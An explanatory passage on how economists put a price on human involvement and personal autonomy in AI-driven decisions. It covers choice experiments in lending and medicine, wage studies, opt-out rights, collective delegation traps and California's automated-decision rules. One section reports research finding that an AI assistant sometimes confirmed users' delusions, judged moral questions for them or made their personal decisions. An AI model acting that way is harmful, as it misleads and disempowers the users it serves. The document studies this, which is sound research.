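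People who won't discuss money may still reveal how much they care by saying what they would do. The OECD describes a British survey on new designs for electricity pylons. The researchers doubted that people who disliked the new pylons would believe an offer of lower bills, so they asked whether these people would sign a petition, write a letter of complaint, or also donate £10 or £30 to a protest group. They assumed a letter took an hour and valued the hour at a third of the person's wage. For a household with £30,000 a year after tax, that comes to £5. Someone who would write the letter but not donate £10 therefore valued keeping the old pylons at between £5 and £15.

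A lending survey could ask how many extra days a borrower would wait for a loan officer's decision. Her answer would be a form of willingness to pay, however, so if she already has a right to a human decision, it would probably understate her loss when that right is removed.

If some people still refuse any trade, their refusals can dominate an average. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 borrowers would give up human review for €60 on average, and the other 100 would not for any sum. If the analyst drops the refusals, the average is €60. If she counts each refusal as €1,000, the average is €154, and at €10,000 it is €1,054. The answers give her no basis for choosing a cap. The median avoids this problem because fewer than half refused, but multiplying it by the number of borrowers does not give the total loss. She should report the €60 average for the 900 and state separately that 100 refused. Officials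 would then have a money value for nine borrowers in ten and would have to decide in some other way how much weight to give the rest.

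## Choice experiments that put a price on human involvement

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers ask respondents to choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes, usually including price, and work out from the choices what each attribute is worth to them. Someone who refuses to name a price for a human decision may still choose between two lenders, one of which charges more and has a loan officer check every application. Much of this research on AI concerns medicine. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, found 27 studies of AI in health care that used the method, eight of which reported values in money.

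### From choices to dollars

The researcher first picks the attributes and a few possible levels for each. She then combines the levels into options and shows respondents two or more options at a time, called a choice set. One about loans might look like this:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Software, checked by a loan officer | Software alone |
| Good applicants refused by mistake | 6 in 100 | 4 in 100 |
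| Wait for a decision | 5 days | 1 day |
| Application fee | $150 | $50 |

The respondent picks a lender from the pair and repeats this with new pairs that have different levels, often about ten times. The loan officer comes with a high fee in some pairs and a low fee in others, so the researcher can separate the effects of the officer and the fee.

To analyse the answers, economists use the random utility model. They assume that a respondent picks the option with the higher utility, U, which measures how much she likes it:

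U = V + e

V depends on the attributes in the table. The term e covers everything the researcher cannot see, such as a bad experience with a bank, and she treats it as random. With invented figures, V might be

V = 0.24 (if an officer checks) − 0.08 × mistakes per 100 − 0.02 × days − 0.004 × fee in dollars

The numbers are the coefficients. For Lender A, V is 0.24 − 0.48 − 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.94. For Lender B, it is −0.32 − 0.02 − 0.20 = −0.54. In the most common version of the model, the logit, the share of people who choose A is

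exp(V of A) ÷ [exp(V of A) + exp(V of B)]

which comes to 40%. In a real study the researcher starts from the shares and has a computer find the coefficients that fit them best.

Willingness to pay (WTP) for an attribute is its coefficient divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed. Suppose a first survey leaves out the row about mistakes, and the coefficient for the officer's check is 0.60. With a price coefficient of −0.004 per dollar, WTP is 0.60 ÷ 0.004 = $150, because a $150 fee lowers V by as much as the check raises it. A second survey includes the row, and the coefficient for the check falls to 0.24, which lowers WTP to $60. The other $90 was for the better decisions that respondents expected from a loan officer.

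In the second survey, avoiding one mistake per 100 applicants is worth 0.08 ÷ 0.004 = $20, so people in the first survey chose as if an officer would prevent four or five mistakes per 100.

The two surveys should be compared in dollars. If respondents in one of them answer more erratically, all its coefficients shrink in proportion, including the one for price, so the dollar values, which are ratios to the price coefficient, stay the same.

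The formula gives the same $60 whether a borrower gains or loses the officer's check, so it misses the usual gap between WTP and willingness to accept. A researcher can look for this gap by including the respondent's current situation as an option and estimating separate coefficients for gains and losses.

### A doctor's oversight in radiation therapy

*Valuing Digital Health*, a doctoral thesis (Lewandowska, 2026), reports an experiment from June 2024 in which 533 Australians imagined needing radiation therapy. They chose 16 times between two treatment centres that both used AI. At some centres, doctors oversaw the AI and approved its recommendations, while at others the AI planned and delivered the treatment by itself. The centres also differed in the AI's accuracy, the wait for treatment, the use of patients' data and the extra cost per visit (A$0, A$35, A$50 or A$100).

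Respondents preferred oversight to a fully autonomous AI, which had a coefficient of −0.24. The thesis values the difference at $79. Its text calls this a premium for the autonomous system, but the negative coefficient means the opposite. The journal version, *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment* (2026), says that people would pay for oversight. Zhang and colleagues also list the $79 as a value for oversight, though they label it as US dollars.

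The amount itself looks wrong. Instead of a single price coefficient, the thesis gives each cost its own score:

| Extra cost per visit | Score |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0.30 |
| $35 | 0.15 |
| $50 | −0.12 |
| $100 | −0.33 |

The thesis prints 0.3 for $100, but scores of this type have to add up to zero, so the $100 score should be −0.33. Raising the extra cost from $0 to $100 then lowers the score by 0.63, or 0.0063 per dollar, which makes oversight worth 0.24 ÷ 0.0063, or about $38. Using the change in score from one cost to the next, as Lewandowska does, gives about $40. The reported $79 is the cost whose score would be −0.24. That would be the right answer only if the score for $0 were zero, but it is 0.30.

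Respondents cared much more about accuracy. The largest accuracy coefficient was 1.32, about twice the effect of a $100 charge, so its dollar value fell outside the survey's price range and Lewandowska could not estimate it. An AI that "sometimes misses cancer" scored higher than one as good as clinicians, so some accuracy labels may be in the wrong rows.

In *Quantifying Accuracy and Cost in Public Preferences for Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the journal, Cheng and Yu welcomed the study and suggested improvements. They pointed out that respondents read about accuracy in words rather than numbers, so "sometimes" could mean one cancer in a thousand to one person and one in twenty to another. Lewandowska, Street and Viney called the comments constructive and offered clarifications in *Author Reply*. In the thesis, Lewandowska accepts that respondents may have relied on their own assumptions,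 but argues that people usually take in the gist of a risk rather than the figures.

Exact figures would not have solved the whole problem, because the accuracy levels describe the AI alone. A doctor who checks an AI's work may catch some of its mistakes, so a respondent who cares only about surviving cancer still has a reason to pay for oversight. In the loan example, the row about mistakes covers the lender's whole procedure, including the officer's check. The Australian survey had no such row, so an unknown part of the $40 is for the accuracy respondents expected oversight to add.

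The average also obscures how much respondents differed. Lewandowska sorted them into four groups, each made up of people with similar preferences. In one group, with about 7% of respondents, the coefficient for an autonomous AI was −3.0, compared with −0.11 to −0.17 in the other three. The people who objected most strongly did not respond consistently to cost, so their objection cannot be converted into dollars. They resemble the borrowers who would not give up human review for any sum, except that this experiment did not require anyone to refuse openly.

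### Seeing a person instead of an AI

The largest values come from a study in Hong Kong. In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, presented in November 2026, Yim, Chung and colleagues asked 713 adults to choose between consultations with a human clinician, an AI, or both. The options also differed in diagnostic accuracy, waiting time, length, follow-up and cost. Respondents valued a consultation with AI alone at US$66.90 to US$157.90 less than one with a human clinician alone, depending on the medical specialty. They preferred the combination to AI alone, but liked it less than a human alone.

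Because the survey listed accuracy in its own row, these figures should reflect expectations about accuracy less than figures from a survey without that row. They still reflect much more than a preference about who decides. A patient may want a clinician to examine her, to notice that she is frightened, or to answer for a mistake. She may also doubt that an AI is as accurate as the survey states. Ignorance about AI is unlikely to explain the whole discount, because people who knew more about AI were not more willing to accept it, and the group most averse to it knew the most.

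Part of the range must also come from differences in price sensitivity between specialties, because the money values varied more than the coefficients for AI-only care. The coefficients ran from −0.56 to −0.82, so the strongest aversion was about one and a half times the weakest, but the highest money value was 2.4 times the lowest. Someone who barely considers cost when imagining a serious illness will seem to place a high money value on everything else.

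Zhang and colleagues list a far smaller value from a Chinese experiment, in which 203 tuberculosis patients valued care from an AI and a physician at US$3.25 more than care from an AI alone. The two studies differ in incomes, illnesses, services and the prices that respondents saw. An analyst who wanted a general value for human involvement in medicine could defend almost any figure between $3 and $158.

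For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, which is similar to a discrete choice experiment. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph, and to choose between pairs of visits that all cost the same. Respondents were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with an AI that was worse than a general practitioner, one as good as a general practitioner raised the chance of a visit being chosen by 19 points, and one as good as a specialist raised it by 25.

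Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital, each added 11 points. Together they added slightly more than a clinician did. If people want a clinician mainly as a guarantee of quality, a regulator could provide some of the same reassurance without a clinician's involvement.

Accuracy often ranks as the most important attribute in such studies. Zhang and colleagues found that effectiveness, which includes accuracy, ranked first in 17 of 30 medical settings. But an attribute's measured importance depends on the range of levels researchers choose. In the loan example, cutting mistakes from 6 in 100 to 4 is worth $40, less than the $60 for an officer's check. If the survey had offered lenders with anything from 1 to 20 mistakes, accuracy would have been worth up to $380 and would have looked far more important than the check, even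 though respondents' preferences were the same.

### Majorities that do not have to pay

Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch surveyed people in six countries and found that strong majorities preferred human deciders, but the question did not include a price. If 80% of people prefer a human decider, they might be willing to pay $500 for a human decision, or only 50 cents.

In *Worse Than Human?* (2021), the American law professors Bambauer and Risch found that lower prices and better accuracy led more people to choose the algorithm over the human. This is consistent with the six-country survey, because a person can prefer a human when price and accuracy are equal and still choose the algorithm when it saves her money.

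In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, a study of consent talks before surgery, participants preferred a doctor to an AI alone, even though the AI gave significantly better information. Their answers imply that they valued having a doctor more than the better information. This does not give a figure in money, because nobody knows what the better information was worth to them.

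Studies of public services show how easily people give up such preferences. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* reports two conjoint experiments in which more than 3,000 Germans chose between pairs of algorithms, either for helping police predict burglaries or for helping doctors predict skin cancer. They could also reject both. The algorithms differed in how many cases they detected, how transparent they were, whether the people affected had a say in their design, and how much they cost each household (€6, €12 or €18 a year).

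In the first experiment, respondents chose between having no algorithm and having one that predicted 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries. They already preferred the algorithm when it predicted 10 and cost €6 a year, even if it was secret and nobody had a say in it. They valued letting the police see roughly how it worked about as much as predicting another 4.5 burglaries per 100. In the second experiment, some respondents saw algorithms that detected 85 to 95 of every 100 cases, and they would give up more than 6 detections per 100 for transparency. People seem more willing to give up accuracy for transparency once a system works well.

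Horvath, James and colleagues varied whether a person made the final decision, which the German researchers did not. Their British conjoint experiment, *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), covered applications for visas and parking permits. More human involvement tended to make AI more acceptable, but accuracy and cost mattered more. For parking permits, respondents preferred officials to have a limited role rather than broad discretion. Applicants may well see discretion as a chance for an official to refuse them.

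### Whose decision it is

In most of these studies, none of the options lets the respondent make the decision. A cancer patient who pays for oversight is paying for a doctor to decide about her, as a borrower might pay for a loan officer to do. Such results are useful for evaluating a rule on human review, but not for estimating how much people value making decisions themselves.

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, come closer, because they varied whether participants kept the final say. In their first experiment, 211 people in Britain imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and compared one human expert with one algorithm. The expert and the algorithm each offered a return of 3% or 21%, and each either invested the money automatically or waited for the participant's approval. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert)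 to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

Raising the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% moved the average answer 2.4 points towards the algorithm, while giving participants the final say over it moved the answer 0.5 points. If preference for the algorithm rises steadily with its return, the final say was worth 0.5 ÷ 2.4 × 18, or almost 4 percentage points of return. On an investment of £1,000, that is about £38. Some of this value must be instrumental, since a person with a veto can stop an investment that looks like a mistake.

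The value seemed to disappear in the second experiment, which used real money. Each of the 210 participants had £1 to invest, and having the final say had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. The small stake cannot fully explain this, because the return on the same £1 still had a large effect. But a sample of this size could miss a modest preference for control, and the incentivised delegation experiments, in which people gave up earnings to stay in control, suggest that such a preference exists.

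A third group of 210 people imagined using a dating service. Having the final say over the algorithm's choice moved their average answer by 1.7 points, while raising the accuracy of its matches from 75% to 95% moved it by 1.3 points. (The three samples total 631 people, although the total in the article's abstract is 841.) People may care more about deciding when no one else can say what a good outcome is. An accurate match is also worth less to someone who can't turn it down.

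Lewandowska's thesis also reports a separate experiment with 82 radiation therapy professionals, most of them in Australia. They compared AI systems that assist staff with systems that work autonomously, so the decisions at stake were their own. On average, an autonomous system would have to save them 32 minutes more per patient to be as attractive as one that assists. At an illustrative wage of $60 an hour, this comes to $32 per patient. About a quarter strongly disliked autonomous systems, while the rest showed no clear preference. Those who objected may have worried about their patients as well as their own role.

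The other clue comes from the row on data in the survey of the public. At some centres, the AI could use a patient's data only with her consent, which gives her a decision of her own. The coefficient for consent was 0.29, slightly larger than the one for a doctor's oversight. Measured from a baseline of no extra cost, consent is worth about $43. The thesis values it at only $2, but this figure seems to come from the same error as the $79. On these numbers, respondents cared about as much about making a small decision themselves as about having a doctor decide on their treatment.

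### The people who live with the decisions

The public's average preference can be a poor guide to what the people affected want. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) examines whether people in the United States and Britain would accept AI that decides on benefits faster but may make more mistakes. The public as a whole would tolerate a modest loss of accuracy in return for speed, but claimants were less willing to accept AI. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when paid for correct guesses.

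Suppose that avoiding an AI decision is worth $50 to a claimant and $5 to anyone else, and that claimants make up a tenth of the population. The average is $9.50. If officials apply that average to 100,000 claimants, they will value the loss at $950,000, while the claimants themselves would value it at $5 million. Surveying claimants separately avoids this mistake, but the amount they are willing to pay still depends on their income. Dong and colleagues asked about speed and accuracy instead of money, so a poor person's answer counts as much as a rich person's.

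### Whether embedding disappears

A respondent in a contingent valuation survey may express her whole attitude to machines in a single answer about lending. In a choice experiment, she has to weigh a human decision against fewer mistakes, a shorter wait and a lower fee, with the amount of each varying from one choice to the next. Choice experiments should therefore pass scope tests more easily, partly because respondents can see the levels change and know they ought to react. It would be more convincing if separate groups, each shown only one level, gave values that differed by a sensible amount.

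Even within a single survey, people do not always value more of a good above less of it. The German respondents valued being asked for their opinion about an algorithm, but they did not clearly value being asked for their consent more, although only consent lets people say no. They also did not seem to care whether independent experts had tested the algorithm thoroughly or the police just had a general idea of how it worked. This looks much like the embedding effect, and it involves the attributes closest to autonomy.

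The simple formula, in which each attribute adds a fixed amount to V, can also hide the problem. Suppose a household would pay $30 for a right to a human decision in lending alone, $30 for the same right in hiring alone, and $34 for both. If a researcher includes both rights as attributes, shows every combination equally often, and uses this formula, she will get about $17 for each right. This is the average of the $30 a right is worth by itself and the $4 it adds when the household already has the other one.

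Her two values add up to $34, which is correct for the package, but $17 is far too low for a law on lending alone. She can correct this by adding to the formula a term for having both rights, which would come to −$26. She needs more respondents to estimate it, and the Australian model, for example, has no such terms.

A choice experiment reduces embedding only among the goods that respondents see together. Separate experiments on lending and hiring would still count roughly the same $30 twice, just as separate surveys would. Respondents also need to understand what the stated cost covers. The Australian survey gave the cost per visit, and radiation therapy usually takes many visits. If a course takes 20 visits and respondents took this into account, the $40 for a doctor's oversight amounts to $800 per course. If they thought $40 was the price for the whole treatment, the value is only $40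 per course.

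## What wages, opt-outs and everyday use reveal

Economists using revealed preference methods look at what people actually give up, rather than what they say they would pay in a choice experiment. If a woman takes a €30 train when she knows she could take a €20 bus, the train must be worth at least €10 more to her than the bus. But if the train is both faster and more comfortable, the €10 doesn't show how much she values comfort alone. Autonomy is hard to value for the same reason, because people almost never buy it by itself. They do choose between jobs that offer more or less of it, so most of the evidence comes from wages.

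### How a wage can contain a price

Suppose two call centres do the same work, but staff decide the order in which they return calls at the first, while software decides it at the second. The second centre has to pay €1 an hour more to fill its posts. The extra euro is a compensating wage difference, meaning pay that makes up for an unattractive feature of a job. Someone who could move to the second centre but stays at the first gives up €1 an hour, so deciding for herself must be worth at least that much to her.

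Even in a labour market that works this smoothly, the euro would measure the value to workers who are nearly indifferent between the two jobs, and they may not be typical. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, estimated that the average applicant for a US call-centre job would give up 8% of her pay for the option to work from home. The tenth who wanted it most would give up at least 21%. About a tenth of hourly workers had the option at the time, so if they were the ones who wanted it most, the wage difference would have been about 21%, more than two and a half times the average value.

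Values inferred from actual wages often have the wrong sign. In US data from 2001 and 2004 that Mas and Pallais analysed, people who could vary their starting and finishing times earned about 6% more than otherwise similar workers who could not. This is probably because workers in demand get both higher pay and better conditions, rather than because employers have to pay people extra to accept control over their hours. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025), a review of this research, concludes that wage comparisons have generally failed to produce reliable values. They assume a competitive market in which nobody could do better by changing employers. In practice, a worker may have low pay and no independence because she hasn't found a better job.

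### What scientists and business owners give up

One way to avoid this problem is to compare several job offers made to the same person, since her ability is the same in all of them. Mas and Pallais describe how Stern (2004) did this for PhD biologists, using real offers, including those they turned down. Jobs with more scope for research paid less, but this became clear only when Stern compared offers made to the same scientist. However, the biologists did not give up pay for autonomy alone, because research can also build a reputation that leads to better jobs later.

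The best-known estimate of what people sacrifice to be their own boss comes from *Does entrepreneurship pay?* (Hamilton, 2000). Hamilton followed real careers and found that people who had been in business for ten years had median earnings 35% below what they could expect in paid employment. Less able employees leaving to start businesses did not explain the gap, and Hamilton concluded that self-employment must bring substantial non-monetary benefits. For someone who could earn €50,000 as an employee, 35% is €17,500 a year, which would be a very high price for independence.

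But this gap is a residual, so it may reflect things other than autonomy. Jovanovic lists several explanations economists have proposed: entrepreneurs may like risk, overestimate their chances, enjoy being self-employed, or report less than they earn. Underreporting could matter a great deal. If the owner who reports €32,500 is leaving out a quarter of her income, she earns about €43,300, and the gap shrinks from 35% to 13%.

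Tax records have since cast doubt on the gap itself. In *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2026) found that self-employed Americans had significantly higher average incomes than matched employees, and faster income growth. They see only a limited role for motives other than money. They and Hamilton can both be right, because Hamilton looked at the median. Suppose nine owners earn €30,000 each and a tenth earns €400,000. Their average is €67,000, but nine of the ten earn less than an employee on €50,000. Bhandari and colleagues distinguish the typical self-employed person from the typical dollar earned in self-employment, which is more likely to go to someone like the tenth owner. The other nine may be giving up €20,000 a year for independence, or they may be hoping to become the tenth. Their earnings are the same in both cases, which is why Freundt and colleagues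 reject such data as a measure of intrinsic value.

### Who sets the schedule

Mas and Pallais avoided unexplained gaps by varying the job descriptions. In 2016 they advertised for telephone interviewers in 68 US metropolitan areas. Each applicant saw two job descriptions and chose the one they would prefer. One was usually an ordinary office job, Monday to Friday from nine to five. Apart from pay, the other differed in one respect, such as who set the hours. The wages differed by a random amount of up to $5 an hour.

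The participants were real job applicants, but their choices were not binding. Mas and Pallais told them that their answers would not affect hiring, and everyone hired received the higher wage and flexible hours whatever they had chosen. The experiment therefore falls between a survey and a market. The table gives the average value of each alternative compared with the ordinary job, at wages of about $17 an hour.

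| Alternative to a nine-to-five weekday job | Average value per hour |
|---|---|
| Worker makes her own schedule | +$0.48 |
| Worker chooses how many hours to work, up to 40 | −$0.22 |
| Employer sets a new schedule every week, possibly with evenings and weekends | −$3.41 |
| Employer sets one schedule before the job starts, possibly with evenings and weekends | −$3.42 |
| Thursday to Monday, nine to five | −$3.27 |

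The $3.41, which is 20% of the wage, shouldn't be cited as the price of losing control to an employer, because applicants were avoiding evenings and weekends and had little objection to short notice. The next two rows show that they disliked the job just as much if the hours never changed, and nearly as much if they knew in advance that they would work weekends. The comparison is not very precise, and within the margins of error applicants might give up as much as about 8% of the wage to avoid changing schedules. It also doesn't isolate autonomy, because the employer sets the hours in both of the jobs worth about −$3.40.

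The first row comes closer. Applicants would give up less than 3% of their pay to make their own schedules, which is surprisingly low because someone who makes her own schedule can still work nine to five. About 60% placed no value on the option, though the top quarter would give up at least 10%. Some people preferred not to have the choice. When Mas and Pallais asked online workers why they would turn down a job with a free choice of hours, the workers typically said that they liked having someone else decide, or feared that they would not make themselves work enough. They resemble the participants who paid to avoid choosing between lotteries.

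Mas and Pallais also asked a nationally representative panel hypothetical questions about similar choices. Respondents would give up 2.5% of their pay to make their own schedules, compared with 2.8% among the applicants. In another check, a job that combined both kinds of flexible hours with the option to work from home was worth $1.17 an hour, while the three features valued separately came to $1.59. The gap was much smaller than in the survey about cleaning up a river and a lake, where the parts were worth three times the whole. People probably give more consistent answers about working hours because they have experience of them.

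### Independence in imaginary jobs

In *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (2019), Maestas, Mullen and colleagues valued independence at work more directly. They gave 1,815 employed Americans ten choices, each between two hypothetical jobs mostly modelled on the respondent's own. The jobs in each pair differed in the wage and two other features. On average, respondents valued being able to work independently, rather than having well-defined tasks, at 3.8% of the wage, or about $1.14 an hour at the sample's average wage.

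Making one's own schedule was worth 9.0%. The University of Oregon's *Study finds job perks may be worth more than a raise* gives 8.9% for the published version. Either figure is about three times the one from the call-centre applicants. This may be partly because Mas and Pallais compared a free schedule with weekday office hours, which suit most people, while Maestas and colleagues started from people's actual jobs.

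Workers differed widely in how much they valued independence. It was worth 5.8% of the wage to college graduates and 11.2% to workers aged 62 and over, but close to nothing to people who had not gone beyond high school. Experienced and educated workers may care more about deciding for themselves, or they may expect to do their jobs better without instructions. If they expect to do better, part of the 5.8% reflects the value of better work rather than of autonomy itself.

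The choices were hypothetical, so Maestas and colleagues compared them with what respondents did over the next three years. With all features combined, people who kept a desirable feature of their job had valued it more in the survey than people who lost it. Among individual features, the difference was clear for a relaxed pace, working from home and training, but not for independence. The check therefore supports the survey method more than it supports the 3.8% estimate.

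The 3.8% is nevertheless the closest thing in this research to a price for autonomy at work. For a warehouse worker who earns $20 an hour for 2,000 hours a year and is about to have software direct her work, it comes to $1,520 a year. If a foreman already tells her which shelf to go to next, the software takes no decision away from her. She loses a human boss, and the 3.8% does not measure that loss. If she currently decides for herself, the $1,520 is what people like her would pay for independence, and she might demand much more to give it up.

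None of these studies varied whether a person or software gives the orders, but the call-centre design could easily be adapted to test this. Applicants for delivery work could choose between a job in which a dispatcher assigns the routes and one in which software does. If the advertisement guaranteed the same routes and, apart from a stated difference in pay, the same earnings, any pay applicants gave up to have the dispatcher would measure a preference for human management. It would not measure the value of deciding for oneself, since drivers don't choose their routes in either job.

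### Rights that few people use

Some laws let people refuse an automated decision, or at least contest it. EU data protection law does this for certain decisions made entirely by software, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Good public figures on the use of these rights are scarce, and the French right to a human re-examination is very new, but we can still work out what such figures could show. Low use, for example, would not necessarily mean that people place little value on these rights.

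Suppose lenders' software refuses 100,000 applicants in a year, and 2,000 of them ask for a human re-examination. Half of the applicants never learned that they could ask, so their failure to do so is not evidence of what they wanted. The other 50,000 knew, but asking takes an evening of paperwork, which they would pay €40 to avoid. The 2,000 who asked must have valued a re-examination at €40 or more. The other 48,000 valued it at less than €40, but they could still have valued it at €35 each, or nearly €1.7 million in total. The 2% rate is therefore fair evidence that the right in its present form does little for the people who don't use it, but poor evidence of how much they would like a person to decide.

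Ignorance on this scale is plausible. Mas and Pallais showed some applicants two jobs, one with a note saying it was unavailable and asking them to pick the other. About 13% picked it anyway. If inattentive applicants chose at random, roughly a quarter of all applicants weren't paying attention, even though they were applying for work and had only two short descriptions to read. A notice about automated decisions at the bottom of a refusal letter probably gets even less attention.

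Use also depends on the default. If a loan officer re-examined every refusal unless the applicant declined, most people would probably accept, and the rate might rise from 2% to 90% without any change in what they wanted. People also have no reason to use a right that gives them no real alternative. An applicant who expects the loan officer to confirm whatever the software decided won't bother with the paperwork. Someone who switches off a personalised feed and finds the replacement dull may switch it back on, even though she would still rather not have software choose what she reads.

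A right can also be valuable to people who never use it. In a given year, most homeowners pay for insurance but make no claim. A borrower may likewise be glad that she can appeal to a person if something goes badly wrong.

High use would be no easier to interpret. People whose loan applications are rejected have an obvious reason to ask for another review, whether a person or software does it. If someone asked for a human decision after the software had approved her loan, that would be much better evidence that she cared who decided. But very few people are likely to ask, because they would be putting their loans at risk.

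### What the use of AI assistants shows

What people pay for AI assistants does not show how much they lose by delegating decisions. A woman who subscribes for €20 a month must think the help is worth at least €20 more than whatever she loses by not deciding for herself, but she could value that loss at €5 or €80.

Researchers can instead study the conversations themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Since a conversation seldom reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly counted conversations that could disempower the user,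 including those in which Claude confirmed a delusion, passed moral judgement for her, or made personal decisions for her.

To produce the counts, one language model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

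The most common kind of severe potential, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. In some conversations about relationships, users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and apparently sent Claude's messages word for word.

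Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message and wrote "it wasn't me". They found actions that conflicted with the user's values in 0.018% of conversations. For a large chatbot with an illustrative 100 million conversations a day, that would be 18,000 a day. They consider such figures a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

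These quantities have no prices, and the only sign of what users thought comes from a separate set of conversations that users had rated. In that set, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. An economist who treated the ratings as revealed preferences would have to count these conversations as especially beneficial. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may capture what people like in the short term at the expense of their long-term interests, but they also allow that people may have a robust desire to defer. If someone approves of a message on Monday and regrets it on Friday, an economist cannot determine from the data which preference should count.

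An analyst also could not take a price from elsewhere and multiply it by the number of conversations that Sharma and colleagues count as disempowering. Their count includes some harms that have nothing to do with who decides, and it leaves out most of the decisions that people hand over, because they do not treat deferring to an AI, or losing a skill, as disempowering in itself. They would not count a borrower who happily lets an assistant pick her lender and gets a loan that suits her. They would count her if the assistant convinced her that her bank was spying on her, even if she went on making every decision herself.

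### When everyone delegates

All of these methods observe people one at a time and take what everyone else does as given. An experiment on social media shows that this can mislead. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked college students what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them, with real money attached to the answers. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much she would value having the other students at her university deactivate their accounts along with her.

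In the 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that users would need to be paid an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. Yet they would pay $28 and $10, respectively, for everyone to leave, themselves included. TikTok therefore has a positive value to its average user by the first measure and a negative value by the second. The answers are consistent, because a student who leaves misses less of what her friends are doing if they leave too.

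Delegating to AI could work the same way, even without the loss of shared knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. Suppose 1,000 people in a town each need a loan, and each values picking her own lender at €15, whatever the outcome. The table shows what one borrower gets from her loan, plus the €15 if she picks the lender herself.

| | Everyone else picks for themselves | Everyone else delegates |
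|---|---|---|
| She picks for herself | €85 + €15 = €100 | €35 + €15 = €50 |
| She delegates | €110 | €80 |

If no one delegates to an AI assistant, each borrower ends up with €100. A borrower who is the only one with an assistant gets an unusually good deal and ends up with €110. Once everyone has one, lenders close their branches and withdraw the offers that made the assistant so useful, which leaves each borrower with €80. Anyone who still applies in person then ends up with €50. Delegating is therefore better for each borrower whatever the others do, so everyone delegates and ends up with €80 instead of €100.

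By this point, every borrower in the town lets an assistant choose her lender. If a researcher asks a borrower how much she would need to be paid to give up her assistant, she will say €30, the difference between the €80 she gets with it and the €50 she would get without it. Multiplying that by the town's 1,000 borrowers values the assistants at €30,000, but they have cost the town €20,000. Before the others began to delegate, she would have given up her assistant for €10, so its apparent value has tripled while everyone has become worse off.

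It would be better to ask what she would pay for the whole town to go back. She would say €20, of which €5 is for a better loan and €15 is for picking it herself. No choice she makes alone would reveal the €20, let alone the €15. Her answer would show only the total, so the researcher would still have to find out how much of it is for the better loan.

No study discussed here has asked people this question about AI, and none of the wages, opt-outs or conversations amounts to a price for the autonomy they lose to it. Researchers could run a small version of the experiment by asking students on a university course how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI assistants for a month, and how much they would pay for everyone on the course to stop. They could then act on some of the answers, as Bursztyn and colleagues did. But they cannot arrange for a country's borrowers or employers to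 stop using AI for a month. To value a loss on that scale, economists would have to go back to asking people how they would vote.

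## How official impact assessments have handled autonomy and dignity

Governments rarely wait for a survey before they regulate, but officials who propose a major rule usually have to publish an impact assessment of its expected costs and benefits. Several of these assessments have covered rules meant to protect people's autonomy or dignity. The closest to the loan example comes from California, whose new rules can entitle a borrower to have a person look at her application.

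### What the California rules require

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy law. Its board adopted the rules on automated decisions on 24 July 2025, in a package that also requires some businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess the risks of using personal data. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

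The rules cover businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million, and smaller ones that handle or sell a lot of personal data. They apply when these businesses use software, without human involvement, to provide or deny someone a loan, housing, education, work or health care. The business must notify people before it uses the software on them. If they ask afterwards, it must explain how the software used their data and how the result affected the decision. It must also let them either opt out and have their case decided another way, or appeal to a human reviewer.

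The business chooses which of the two to offer. A lender can therefore put every application through software, as long as rejected borrowers can appeal to someone with the authority to reverse the decision. An employer does not have to offer either if it uses the software only to judge how well applicants would do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

The definition of human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and is able to change the decision. A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends does not meet this definition, so a lender that relies on one still has to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

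A new Colorado law takes effect on the same day, replacing one the state never implemented. It also covers insurance and public benefits, and applies to software that materially influences an outcome even if it only assists a person's decision. But Zweifel-Keegan notes that California goes further by requiring an opt-out or a human appeal.

### Costs in dollars, benefits in words

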